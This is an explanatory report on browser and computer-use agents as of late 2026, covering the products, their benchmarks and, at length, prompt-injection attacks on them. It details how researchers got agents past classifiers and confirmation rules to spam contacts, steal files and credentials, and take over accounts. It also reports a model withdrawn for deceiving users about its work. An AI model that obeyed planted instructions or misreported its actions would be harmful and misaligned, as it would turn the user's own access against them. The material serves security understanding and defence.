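# Browser and computer-use agents across AI companies: shared weaknesses, shared defences and how their security compares

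## What are browser agents and computer-use agents?

A browser agent is an AI system that reads web pages and acts on them for a user by clicking, typing and navigating. A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a whole computer, including desktop applications and files, through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Both are built on a large language model, a program trained to continue a sequence of text, and many current models also accept images. Because these agents work through the same interface as a person, they can use websites and applications whose makers never planned for automation. According to *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), Anthropic gave developers its first tools of this kind in October 2024. As of late 2026, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Perplexity and others offer similar tools.

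### The observe-and-act loop

The model produces text, some of which is a structured request for an action, such as a click at a certain point. A separate program, which engineers often call the harness, carries out the request and sends back a new view of the screen. OpenAI's *Computer use* guide, as of June 2026, describes the cycle in five steps: send the task, inspect the actions the model returns, run them in order, capture the updated screen and send it back, and repeat until the model returns no more actions. Google's instructions to developers, as of September 2026, describe the same cycle in four steps, and Microsoft summarises its version as screenshot, action, screenshot.

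The model's input grows with each step of the loop. According to *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study of browser-agent security, the model chooses its next action based on the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and the past observations and actions.

Suppose a user asks a browser agent to move a dental check-up from Tuesday to Thursday afternoon. (The clinic is invented; the formats follow Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the documentation for a toolset whose version number dates it to August 2026.) What enters the model first is all text: the standing instructions, the user's sentence, and a list of available actions, 27 of them by default, including ones to open an address, read a page, click and take a screenshot. The model returns two requests, to open the clinic's website and to read the page. The harness runs both and sends back the tab's title and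 address, followed by a list of what is on the page:

```
heading "Your appointments" [ref_1]
text "Tue 8 December, 10:00, check-up" [ref_2]
button "Reschedule" [ref_3]
button "Cancel appointment" [ref_4]
link "Patient reviews" [ref_5]
```

The model returns a click on ref_3. It receives a one-line acknowledgement and a new reading of the page, where a calendar has opened. If the clinic's web developers never named the calendar's day buttons, the new list shows them without labels, and the model requests a screenshot. It receives an image of the browser window and returns its next click as pixel coordinates for the spot where the square for the 10th appears. Another screenshot shows the free times for that day. The model clicks 14:30 and then the Confirm button, though a cautiously designed harness would pause before that last click to ask the user. The final observation is a line on the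 page giving the new date and time. The model reports this to the user and requests no further actions, so the loop ends.

Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documentation warns that Claude, the company's model, sometimes proceeds as if its actions succeeded without checking the result, and suggests telling the model to take a screenshot after each step.

Developers can also let the agent take several actions in each pass through the loop. Claude can return several actions at once, which the harness runs in order until one fails. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI recommends letting the model write a short script, which can include its own loops and conditions. Both methods save time, but the agent does more between observations. Anthropic therefore tells developers who want human approval to require it before each individual action, because a batch can complete a multistep operation in one turn.

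### Screenshots and page structure

A screenshot shows layout, colour, pictures and charts, and every kind of device can supply one, so *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) used screenshots alone to test agents across Windows, Linux, macOS, iOS, Android and the web. But the model has to work out from pixels what is a button and exactly where it is. Vardanyan, the founder of a start-up that runs a browser agent, found in October 2025 that one commercial agent frequently picked the wrong day in a date picker with 24-pixel cells, and sometimes took several minutes to enter a single date. Models have improved since. In the *OS-Omni* tests, from November 2026, the three leading models beat the human success rate on Linux from screenshots alone.

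A screenshot also shows only the part of the page visible in the window. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, point out that an agent working from images may have to scroll and look again before it can press a button further down the page. An agent that reads the page's structure may have that button in its list from the start.

That structure comes in two forms. The browser turns a page's HTML code into a tree of elements called the document object model (DOM). It also maintains a much shorter accessibility tree for screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people. This tree gives each element's name and its role, such as button or link. In Vardanyan's example, a form field for entering a weight takes more than 100 lines of HTML but only about two entries in the accessibility tree. The clinic's list above comes from such a tree. A reference like ref_3 still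 works when the layout shifts, whereas a click at fixed coordinates would land in the wrong place. Anthropic adds that reading the tree often uses fewer tokens (the fragments of text or image that a model processes) than a screenshot does.

The tree leaves out whatever the browser cannot describe. Anthropic lists video, remote desktops, many elements inside frames from other websites, and interfaces drawn on a canvas, a blank area that a program paints for itself (Google Sheets works this way). The tree also lacks names that developers never supplied. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined a 2024 collection of Android screens and found no description on about 43% of the elements that needed one. For text fields, checkboxes and other input controls, the share was 73%, or 69% if the hint text inside a field counts as a name. The study covers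 phone apps, not websites, and its overall figure is a ceiling because some of the unlabelled images are probably decoration. Still, descriptions are missing most often on the controls that take in data, where a wrong guess does the most harm.

Kang and colleagues note that an agent that reads a page's code also receives any text that the page hides or places off-screen. Screenshots are closer to what the user sees, but some differences remain. *When Agents See Differently* (2026) describes faint, low-contrast text that a person would hardly notice but that is still present in the image's pixels.

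Many builders combine the two. The *Screenshots* page in the manual for Playwright, a common browser-automation tool, recommends using the accessibility tree to read text and press buttons, and screenshots to check layout or read charts. Anthropic gives much the same advice for browsers, but its tool for operating a whole desktop uses only screenshots and coordinates.

### Where an agent runs

In commercial services, the language model runs on the company's servers, which receive page text or screenshots wherever the browser is running. The machine on which the agent clicks varies, and it largely determines how much an error or an attack can reach.

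Some agents work inside the user's own browser, either as a built-in feature or through an extension such as Anthropic's. They can use websites where the user is already logged in. Most of the convenience comes from this, since the agent can open the clinic's page without a password. But the agent also has the user's authority there and in the user's email, bank and shopping accounts.

An agent on the user's desktop has wider access. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* describes a feature that lets the model open applications on a Mac, click, type and view the screen. Unless restricted, such an agent can access local files, installed programs and any browser that is open and logged in.

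The third arrangement gives the agent a separate computer, usually a virtual machine in the cloud. A developer can run the machine themselves, rent it from a specialist firm, or use a browser that OpenAI hosts. A fresh machine holds no personal files and no open accounts, so the agent can reach only what somebody puts there. To move the check-up, the user would have to log in to the clinic on that machine, or the developer would have to supply a password. The clinic account would then be exposed, but the isolation would still protect everything else the user owns. When a task requires a login, Anthropic advises using a dedicated account with few privileges, and OpenAI recommends limiting which parts of the network the machine can contact.

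### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is the planting of text or images in content an agent reads, to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may do so. Security writers sometimes also use the term for users' own attempts to get round a model's rules. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, call those attempts "chat jailbreaks" and distinguish them from "agent hijacking", which is the threat to people who send an agent onto the web.

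The weakness arises because a language model receives system instructions, the user's request, earlier actions and web pages as one continuous sequence of tokens. Developers divide the sequence with role tags, which mark each stretch as coming from the system, the user or a tool. Web pages get the tool tag, which is supposed to mean that the model may use their content but must not obey instructions in it. But the tags are also tokens in the sequence, and a model follows them only as far as it has been trained to. Ye and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which moving an instruction from one role to another often left the output unchanged.

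Older technologies also mixed commands with data, but engineers could separate them. Telephone networks once carried control tones on the same line as voices, so a caller who whistled the right note could operate the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes the fix, a new signalling system that moved the commands to a separate channel and became standard in the 1980s. In databases, parameterised queries guarantee that user input never runs as a command. David C argues that a language model cannot separate commands from data in this way, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far, and that prompt injection may therefore never go away entirely. This argument applies to models as companies now build them, and a harness outside the model can still block an action whatever the model outputs.

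Zverev and colleagues illustrate this mixing with a shop page that reaches the model as a few lines in the same format: a product and its price, a customer's review containing an order to email a stranger, and the user's saved card. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) traces the danger to this loss of separation. In an ordinary browser, the text of an advertisement cannot press the shop's checkout button. But once the harness has turned the page into one text or one image, the model receives the advertisement and the button together, and the advertisement's text can lead the agent to press the button with the user's authority. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program that an attacker tricks into using powers the attacker lacks.

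### Three sources of harm

An outside attacker could disrupt the dentist's appointment by posting a patient review with instructions for agents to cancel the booking. Zverev and colleagues note that such an attacker could also use their own website or a frame, such as an advertisement, inside someone else's page. A malicious user could have the agent fill every free slot under false names. The agent could also make a mistake, such as pressing Cancel instead of Reschedule.

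These problems need different remedies. Asking the user to confirm before the final action may catch a planted instruction or a mistake. It won't stop a malicious user, who will approve the action, so in that case the model has to refuse or the company has to detect and stop the abuse.

The agent's own error is probably the most frequent of the three, since it needs no adversary. On the 300 tasks that Shen and colleagues set, the best agent, running Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 68.5%, compared with 77.3% for people, and no model got above 41.7% on iPhone tasks. Most of those failures presumably left a job undone and hurt nobody, but some would do harm outside a test. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a mistake that would only be text in a conversation can become a deleted file, a leaked secret or an unintended transfer when the model operates real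 software. The paper attributes such mistakes partly to incomplete observation, since windows change between observations and a permission prompt may appear after the model has made its plan.

Besides training their models, companies add protections around them, called safeguards, such as classifiers, permissions and confirmations. A classifier is a smaller model that screens content or actions and flags or blocks suspicious ones. Anthropic, for example, runs classifiers on the page text and screenshots that its tools return. When developers release a model, they report its safety tests and safeguards in a document called a system card.

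## Which companies offer these agents, and how have the products grown alike?

The first products had little in common. Anthropic released a tool for programmers, Google released a browser extension, OpenAI released a website whose agent had its own remote browser, and Perplexity released a browser. As of December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic sell nearly the same products: a desktop app that can operate the computer, an extension for the user's own Chrome, and an agent that keeps working while the user is away. Google and Meta offer some of these.

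### From the first beta to the end of Atlas

Anthropic released the first of these agents in October 2024, as a public beta of computer use for its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model. Developers could use the feature through Anthropic's API, the interface that lets other programs call a model. According to Windows Central's *Anthropic's upgraded Claude AI model outperforms OpenAI-o1 in coding*, the company described computer use as slow and often error-prone. The model had trouble with scrolling and zooming, and it could miss a pop-up notification. Replit, an early adopter that makes programming tools, used it to check apps while its own coding agent was still building them.

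Google announced Project Mariner, a research prototype in the form of a Chrome extension, on 11 December 2024. By May 2025, US subscribers to Google's most expensive AI plan could use it. In October 2025, Google gave developers a preview of a specialised model, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. 9to5Google's *‘Gemini 2.5 Computer Use’ model enters preview with strong web, Android performance* identified it as the model behind both Mariner and the agent features in Google Search. Mariner never became a mass product, and Google closed it on 4 May 2026. Seven weeks later, *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash* (Quiros, 2026) announced that computer use was now a built-in tool of Google's main Flash model, so developers no longer needed a separate model.

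OpenAI released Operator, its first agent of this kind, to Pro subscribers in the US on 23 January 2025. *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes it as a research preview of an agent with its own browser. On 17 July 2025 the company merged Operator into ChatGPT as ChatGPT agent, which had its own computer instead of only a browser. Both ran on remote machines, so users had to log in again wherever a task needed an account.

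Putting the agent in the browser a person already uses removes that inconvenience. Perplexity, an AI search company, released its Comet browser in July 2025, and OpenAI followed on 21 October with ChatGPT Atlas, a browser for the Mac. Paying users could switch on Atlas's agent mode, which worked on the sites they were already logged in to. According to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, the agent could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions, or reach other apps and the file system. Users could also start it in a logged-out mode, without the cookies that keep a browser signed in to websites.

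Atlas lasted less than ten months. In March 2026 OpenAI said it would combine Atlas, the ChatGPT desktop app and Codex, its coding agent, into one application. In July it gave users about 30 days to export their bookmarks, and on 9 August it shut the browser down. OpenAI never released the Windows and phone versions it had promised at launch. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* directed people to the desktop app for longer tasks and to a Chrome extension for help while browsing. The company didn't say that Atlas had failed to win users, but it is easier to persuade people to install an extension for the browser they already have than to install a new browser.

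### The products in December 2026

The ChatGPT desktop app now has three plugins for acting on a screen, according to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*. "Computer" operates desktop programs, for example to find over-budget categories in a spreadsheet or start a playlist in Spotify. "Browser" opens pages in a browser inside the app, and "Chrome" works in the user's regular browser through an extension.

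ChatGPT's built-in browser and Chrome extension differ mainly in which logins they use. According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, the built-in browser has its own cookies and history, while the extension uses the user's existing Chrome profile, open tabs and signed-in sessions. OpenAI also has a cloud browser, which runs remotely and can continue a task in the background.

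OpenAI upgraded the extension in October 2026. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs* reports that ChatGPT can now read a user's open tabs. In Work mode, meant for longer tasks, it can also send messages, fill in forms and download files. The upgrade covers all ChatGPT plans, and the extension also runs in Edge, Brave and Opera, which share Chrome's underlying code. The extension's listing in Google's store showed about 7 million users.

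The bigger new product was "dots", which OpenAI launched on 29 September 2026. A dot is an always-on agent with its own cloud computer and browser. Shivam (2026) reports in *OpenAI DevDay 2026* that a dot can follow up on tasks, handle recurring work and delegate to other agents, and that users can contact it through ChatGPT, text messages, email or Slack. Customers on the Pro, Business Premium and Enterprise plans got dots first.

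Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) summarises a trial by Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer. Newton was impressed with his dot, which turned down a radio interview that clashed with his calendar and drafted an email to a lawyer. It also helped fill in an insurance broker's form by finding the company's lease, looking things up on city websites and checking budget documents. One day before the launch, OpenAI had said it was scrapping a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in part because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done. Users of an agent that works unattended depend heavily on an honest account of what it did. Executives stressed that dots would run on GPT-6 Astra, which they called much better aligned.

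Anthropic's counterpart to the ChatGPT extension is Claude in Chrome, available on all its paid plans. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*, the agent can work across a group of tabs, run tasks on a schedule, and continue while the user looks at something else, as long as Chrome stays open. People can start it from a side panel in the browser, from Claude Code (a programming agent) or from Claude Cowork (an agent for office work). For most subscribers, the side panel is now a Cowork session, which they can pick up later on a phone. Anthropic has also begun to add a browser to the Claude desktop app, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. Anthropic's desktop feature for the Mac, described earlier, covers other applications.

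Claude Duet, from October 2026, is the closest equivalent to a dot. Reuters described it as a proactive assistant for professionals and small-business owners. It monitors the user's connected apps, gives a daily briefing, schedules meetings, builds financial forecasts and can pay through two digital wallets. Duet opened as a preview with a waiting list, for US subscribers on the Pro and Max plans. It does much of its work through more than 6,000 connectors, direct links to services such as Gmail and Slack, so it doesn't have to click through their websites. Anthropic acknowledged that Duet can misjudge what is urgent and is less good at personal tasks such as booking tickets.

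In November 2026, Google added computer use to the Gemini app for macOS. The News International's *Google adds AI-powered computer use to Gemini app on macOS* reports that the agent can handle local files, native Mac applications and websites in a single task. It works in the background while the user does something else, and a live preview in the chat shows its progress. At launch, it was available only in English, to US subscribers on one of three paid plans.

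Meta promoted Muse, a personal agent for consumers, in September 2026. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg presented it as a future peer of Instagram and WhatsApp, and Reuters reported millions of downloads by October. Perplexity, which already had Comet, built a system in February 2026 that navigates a virtual computer to complete tasks, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*.

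Microsoft, Amazon and Opera entered the market in 2025. Microsoft added a computer-use tool to Copilot Studio, its kit for building business agents, in April, and introduced an experimental Copilot Mode in its Edge browser in July. Amazon released Nova Act, a toolkit for developers of browser agents, in March. Opera began shipping Neon, a subscription browser with a built-in agent, in September. In China, ByteDance published UI-TARS, a publicly downloadable model for operating screens, in January 2025. These products have probably changed a good deal since launch, given how fast OpenAI replaced its own.

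The table compares the products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

| Product | Where it runs | Logged-in accounts | Local files | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Computer plugin | Apps on the user's computer | Those open in the apps | Yes | GPT-6.2 Astra or Sol, since November 2026 |
| ChatGPT, built-in browser | Desktop app on macOS and Windows | After the user signs in there | Can download files | As above |
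| ChatGPT, Chrome extension | The user's Chrome, Edge, Brave or Opera | Yes | Can download files; others through the desktop app | As above |
| Dots | Their own cloud computer | Connected services | Through connected services | GPT-6 Astra, at launch in September 2026 |
| Claude in Chrome | The user's Chrome | Yes | With the Claude desktop app open | Any public Claude model |
| Claude computer use | The user's Mac | Those open in apps and browsers | Yes | A Claude model |
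| Claude Duet | Phone apps and the Claude website | Connected apps | Through connectors | Claude Opus 5.5, at launch in October 2026 |
| Gemini for macOS | The user's Mac | Those open in the apps | Yes | A Gemini model |

The GPT-6.2 entries follow IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), which dates the launch to 17 November.

### Where the products agree and where they differ

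The most important change for security is that these agents can access more of the user's computer. In October 2025, OpenAI did not let Atlas's agent download files or access other applications. A year later, ChatGPT could do both once the user installed the relevant plugin and approved its permissions. On a Mac, ChatGPT can also use Computer History, an optional record of what the user did earlier in chosen apps and websites. At installation, Claude in Chrome asks for permission to download files and for Chrome's "debugger" permission, which lets it click, type and take screenshots. Google's Mac agent could access local files, applications and websites from launch.

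The companies seem to have built similar products for ordinary commercial reasons. Many useful tasks need an account, which favours the user's own browser. Office work moves between websites and documents, which favours the desktop. Watching an agent work for an hour is a nuisance, so the companies have added schedules, background work and cloud machines. Any competitor would face the same needs. As a result, an agent such as Duet, which monitors connected apps, reads messages that the user has not yet seen and never asked it to open.

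Some differences remain, and a few of them could affect safety:

- Muse is free, and Zuckerberg has said that Meta plans to fund it by taking a cut of transactions. Meta would then earn money when the agent buys something, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic charge subscriptions for dots and Duet.
- Anthropic supports its extension only in Google Chrome on a computer, while OpenAI's works in several related browsers.
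- A Claude in Chrome user can choose any of Anthropic's public models, including older or smaller ones. Resistance to attack varies between models, so a good test result for the newest one doesn't automatically apply to everybody who has the extension.
- With a beta feature on macOS, Claude can ask the password manager 1Password to fill in a login after the user approves with a fingerprint or face scan, and the model never receives the password. OpenAI tells users to type credentials into the browser themselves and never into the chat.

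The companies also divide the work between user and agent differently, asking for different permissions and barring different actions. They offer developers different tools.

### How capable the agents are

Agents have improved very quickly on OSWorld, a test of short tasks on a real desktop. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model in Anthropic's 2024 beta, scored 14.9% from screenshots alone, according to LLM Stats' *OSWorld Screenshot-only*. OpenAI reported a score of 38.1% for the model behind Operator in January 2025. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 86.0% on Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). That last score is from a later, revised version of the test, so it isn't exactly comparable with the first two, but it leaves little room for improvement.

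In June 2026, Mengqi Yuan and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong's XLANG Lab published a harder successor, *OSWorld 2.0*. Its 108 tasks are whole workflows in which an agent must carry information from one application to another to complete a final product. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, a skilled person needs a median of about 1.6 hours per task. One task is to claim a reimbursement in an expenses system, and another is to fill in an application for a US student visa.

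The benchmark has two scores, which give quite different impressions. Tasks have an average of 27 checkpoints each. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints that the agent satisfies, while the full completion score counts only the tasks in which it satisfies all of them. For example, one task is to choose the Deluxe Suite at a certain Paris hotel and stop before the page for personal details. An agent that found the hotel but picked the wrong room could still get partial credit, even though the result would be of little use to a traveller.

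In late 2026, Claude Opus 5 ranked first on the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard from Snorkel AI, a data company that supported the benchmark. It had 44.3% full completion and a 77.7% partial score, so the best agent on the board left more than half the tasks unfinished or wrong in some detail. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 had led with 20.6% full completion. The rise is steep, but its exact size is uncertain because the board has a second entry for Opus 5 at the same setting, with 31.4% full completion and a 68.3% partial score. Snorkel doesn't explain the difference on the board. The most likely reason is that the benchmark has had two releases, which differ in both tasks and grading, according to Steel.dev's tracker of published scores.

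For a comparison between companies, the fairest figures come from the subset of tasks that works without internet access, in the August release. Partial scores there are:

- 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra
- 70.5% for GPT-6.1 Sol
- 70.2% for Claude Opus 5
- 69.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon

The top and bottom scores on that list are 3.4 points apart, and even these scores come from different test conditions. Google reported its best of three runs, OpenAI reported its highest score at any effort setting, and the benchmark's own researchers ran Claude. The order could easily change if all the models were tested the same way. Anthropic reported a higher score, 77.9%, for Claude Fable 5.1, but that score isn't comparable because Anthropic modified the tasks and the grading for that run.

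Chinese models are quickly catching up with these. In September, the *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) from Yutori, a start-up that builds its own agents, listed Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with a partial score of 58.3%, compared with 22.1% for the earlier Kimi 2.6. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, MiniMax's M3.1 Flash fully completed 26.9% of tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best model until September, completed 27.3%.

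Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since most of these runs. On another test, Agents' Last Exam, Snorkel AI lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 47.5%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 46.9% and Alibaba's Qwen 4 at 46.7%. OpenAI claims a 5.5-point lead over Fable 5.2 on the same test, but it uses partial credit, and Fable's score covers 113 of the 122 tasks. Agents' Last Exam is also a less direct measure of computer use, because it tests professional work in general and doesn't focus on operating a screen.

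Speed has improved along with accuracy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* estimates from simulations that the model takes roughly 40 minutes per task on the offline subset, compared with 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is well under the 1.6 hours a person typically needs on the full set. Even so, Forlini judged in September 2026 that computer use was not yet part of how most people work.

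## How does a web page or an email take control of an agent?

An attacker takes control of an agent by getting it to treat planted text as part of the user's request. Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* describes one such attack on ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's former browser, from start to finish, including the attempts that failed. Zenity, which sells security software for AI agents, reported the attack to OpenAI on 11 January 2026 and made it public that August.

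### From a newsletter to a WhatsApp message

Zenity's researchers planted a comment under a popular post on X that led to a website they had built. In the test, the user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter from the thread. The agent read the comment while reading the thread and followed it to the researchers' site, where signing up seemed to involve a few extra tasks, including sending messages on WhatsApp. The agent opened WhatsApp Web, where the user was already logged in, read the contact list and sent a message to every contact, without any further clicks from the user.

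Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam* reports that the message included a request for each recipient to sign up for the newsletter too. The attack could therefore spread, though presumably only through recipients who also had an agent sign them up. WhatsApp had no flaw. Its encryption worked, and its servers received ordinary messages from a logged-in account.

Zenity calls the technique intent collision because the agent merges the user's request and the attacker's instructions into one plan. Signing up for something often takes several steps, and the attacker's instructions presented messaging strangers as one of them. This made the messages look like part of the task, whereas a bare order to send them would have had no obvious connection with a newsletter.

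The agent met five protections on the way, in this order:

1. The model could have ignored the comment, as the role tag on web content is supposed to ensure. But the user had asked for something from the thread, so following a link in the thread looked like doing what the user wanted.
2. A classifier examined the researchers' website. It caught their first version, which simply spelled out the instructions, and the agent refused to continue. (A page like that had been enough to hijack Perplexity's Comet.) The researchers then built a more convincing site and found, partly by accident, that the classifier had gaps in what it covered.
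3. Another classifier looked for the typical wording of prompt injections. It also caught the plain version, but it was much less sensitive to text unlike the examples it had apparently learned from, and a rewritten version got through.
4. Atlas halted without explanation when the agent tried to open WhatsApp, and a ribbon on the screen turned from blue to red. The researchers first suspected a ban on the address. It turned out to be one more classifier, which judged whether the user really wanted the agent to act on a sensitive site. A tighter link between the newsletter and the messages satisfied it.
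5. Atlas's standing instructions told the model to ask the user before sending a message. The planted text claimed that the user had already agreed and that the whole thing was only a test, so the agent did not ask.

The ribbon stayed red while the messages went out. Each of the five protections depended on a model's judgement of text that the attacker had partly written, whereas a confirmation enforced by the harness would not have. Atlas did have a hard-coded limit on the final button of a purchase. Zenity tried for a couple of days to break that limit and failed, although in a second test the agent got an Amazon order placed by another route.

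The user could have prevented this more simply, whatever the model concluded, by starting the agent in Atlas's logged-out mode or signing out of WhatsApp Web beforehand. The agent would then have found a login page instead of a contact list. Somebody watching the screen might also have noticed the red ribbon and stopped the agent, but would have had to guess what the colour meant.

Zenity had to adjust the attack a good deal before it worked, and it gives no success rate for the finished version. Like the other demonstrations below, this one shows that the attack is possible, but it is not evidence of how often attackers try such attacks or would succeed.

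### Text and images hidden in pages

Zenity's comment was visible to anyone who looked, but earlier researchers had hidden their instructions from people. In August 2025 Brave, which makes a rival browser with its own AI assistant, Leo, showed that Comet could pick up instructions written in white on a white background. Such text can sit in any web page or PDF that the agent processes while carrying out a request, according to Bug's *AI preglednici i agentski AI*, a Croatian article about the test.

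In October, Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025) reported that Comet also took instructions from text that a person could not see in a screenshot. In Fellou, a smaller AI browser, instructions on a page took effect when the agent navigated to it. Developers therefore can't solve the problem by having the agent read only page code or only screenshots.

OpenAI launched Atlas on the day Brave published these results. Its security chief acknowledged that attackers might try to bias an agent's opinion while it shopped, or get it to leak private email and credentials. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quoted the statement and noted that Brave had shown other companies' agents leaking data in this way the day before. Within two days of the launch, Nolan (2025), in *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks*, reported fears that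 attackers could use Atlas to steal data or even empty bank accounts.

OpenAI seems to have learned from its competitors' problems. *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, a page by one of Brave's researchers, credits OpenAI with building several of Brave's recommendations into Atlas. That may partly explain why Atlas refused the plain version of Zenity's attack and Comet did not.

Attackers can also hide instructions in a web address. Cato CTRL, the research team of a network-security company, put them in the last part of the address, which the browser never sends to the website. The page stays unchanged, so its owner has no way to notice. *‘HashJack’ Exposes AI Browser Weakness as Microsoft and Perplexity Patch, Google Declines*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that the attack affected Copilot in Edge, Comet and Gemini in Chrome but not Claude in Chrome or Atlas.

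In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (January 2026), Trail of Bits described planted-page attacks on several agents, ranging from feeding the user false information to leaking data from one website to another. The consultancy attributed the attacks to inadequate isolation between the agent and the sites it visits.

### Emails and calendar invites

A web page with planted instructions has no effect until someone sends an agent to it. An email or calendar invite arrives whether or not the user wants it, and sorting messages is one of the tasks people most like to give an agent. A proactive agent such as Claude Duet might read messages without being asked.

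Zenity named its attacks of this type PleaseFix, after ClickFix, a scam in which criminals persuade people to run harmful commands on their own computers. It published the first on 3 March 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Zenity warns of inherent security risks in agentic browsers* (2026). The attack targeted Comet with an invitation that looked like a real meeting request. When the user asked the agent to deal with it, the agent searched the computer's folders, read files and sent the contents to the researchers. Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* adds that the agent still returned the answer the user expected, so nothing looked wrong.

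A second version used the 1Password password manager. If the user had left the 1Password extension unlocked, the agent could open it and take individual passwords or take over the whole account. 1Password's software worked as designed, since the agent operated it with the owner's access. Particle.news' *Zenity Labs Details ‘PleaseFix’ Flaws in Agentic Browsers* reports that the company later published advice on tightening its settings.

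The file theft would have failed on Atlas because its agent had no access to the file system. This kind of protection doesn't depend on recognising an attack.

The version of the attack for Claude in Chrome, which Zenity made public in August 2026, began with an email. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* reports that the user asked Claude to summarise the latest messages, one of which contained invisible instructions. Claude's safeguards should have kept it from running the attacker's code, but the researchers disguised the code as a routine software component. Once running, the code could use every account open in the browser. It copied the inbox and shared all the user's Google Drive files with an account the researchers controlled.

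Access to the inbox also gave the researchers a way into the user's Slack and X accounts. They requested a new login or a password reset, and the agent watched Gmail for the verification codes and passed them on. Many services verify logins and password resets by email, so an agent that can read an inbox can often get into accounts that the user never connected to it.

Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* (2026) reports that the attack worked even when Claude was set to ask before acting. Either the approval requests did not cover the harmful step, or they described it in a way a user would accept. The article doesn't explain which, and the difference matters to anyone who relies on those requests.

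### False premises

The planted text in the WhatsApp attack told the agent it was only in a test. LayerX, a browser-security company that Akamai has since bought, built an attack around a similar false premise. It called the attack BioShocking, after the video game BioShock, whose main character has been brainwashed into obeying a certain phrase.

LayerX made a web page with a puzzle and asked each agent to solve it. The puzzle rewarded wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5. After the agent had accepted this, the next step was to open a link and copy the contents of a text box. The link led to the user's work account on GitHub, a service where programmers store code, and the text was a set of login credentials. The agents copied the credentials, handed them over and finished the game.

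*Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 24 June 2026) reports that all six products LayerX tested failed: Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark Browser, Sigma Browser and Anthropic's Chrome extension. None of the agents flagged the theft as a breach of its rules.

This result calls for some caution because the user has to ask the agent to play a game on a stranger's website, which is a less common request than summarising email. LayerX also used a harmless text file, and a model might conceivably be less careful with dummy credentials than with real ones. Still, winning a puzzle doesn't justify opening somebody's work account, and a sensible human assistant would have stopped before doing so.

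LayerX thinks an agent's caution depends on its belief that its actions have real consequences. If so, an attacker who controls what the agent reads can weaken that caution without arguing against any particular rule. The company recommends that agents ask for confirmation before they read data from logged-in accounts, that users be able to limit what an agent may touch, and that agents raise an alarm when a page claims the usual rules don't apply. A harness can enforce confirmations and limits even when the model has been misled. The alarm is less dependable because it would need another judgement about text, and Zenity got past several such judgements in Atlas.

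### Malicious extensions

Attackers can also take control of an agent through browser extensions, the small programs people add to a browser to block advertisements or check spelling. In September 2026 Gal Weizman, a researcher at Forever Security, published BragJack, a technique that one malicious extension could use to take over five products. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) lists them as Chrome's Gemini assistant, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome.

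BragJack exploits the split between the model, which runs on the company's servers, and the browser component that carries out its actions. This component accepts commands only from a few trusted web pages, such as Google's Gemini app. Weizman's extension had ordinary permissions to change web pages and network traffic. It used them to insert its own code into a trusted page, and from there it could send commands to the component.

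Weizman calls this prompt forcing. Ankura (2026), a consultancy, explains that the attacker's text arrives where the user's requests normally do, so the model's defences never treat it as untrusted content. Even a model that resisted every prompt injection would still carry out the attacker's instructions.

The effects differed between products:

- In Chrome, the extension could read local files and take screenshots, and it could potentially reach the camera and microphone.
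- Comet's agent trusted several of Perplexity's web addresses, and the company had protected one of them, a test site, less well than the rest. In the demonstration, the agent read the five latest emails in an account, summarised them and sent the summary to another address, according to Clubic's *Des chercheurs ont réussi à détourner les fonctions IA de Chrome*.
- Edge separates a mode for thinking from a mode for acting. Weizman found a flaw in the timing of the switch between them, and forced prompts could get through as actions.
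- The way into Claude in Chrome was one of Anthropic's marketing pages, which could pass prompts to the extension's side panel.

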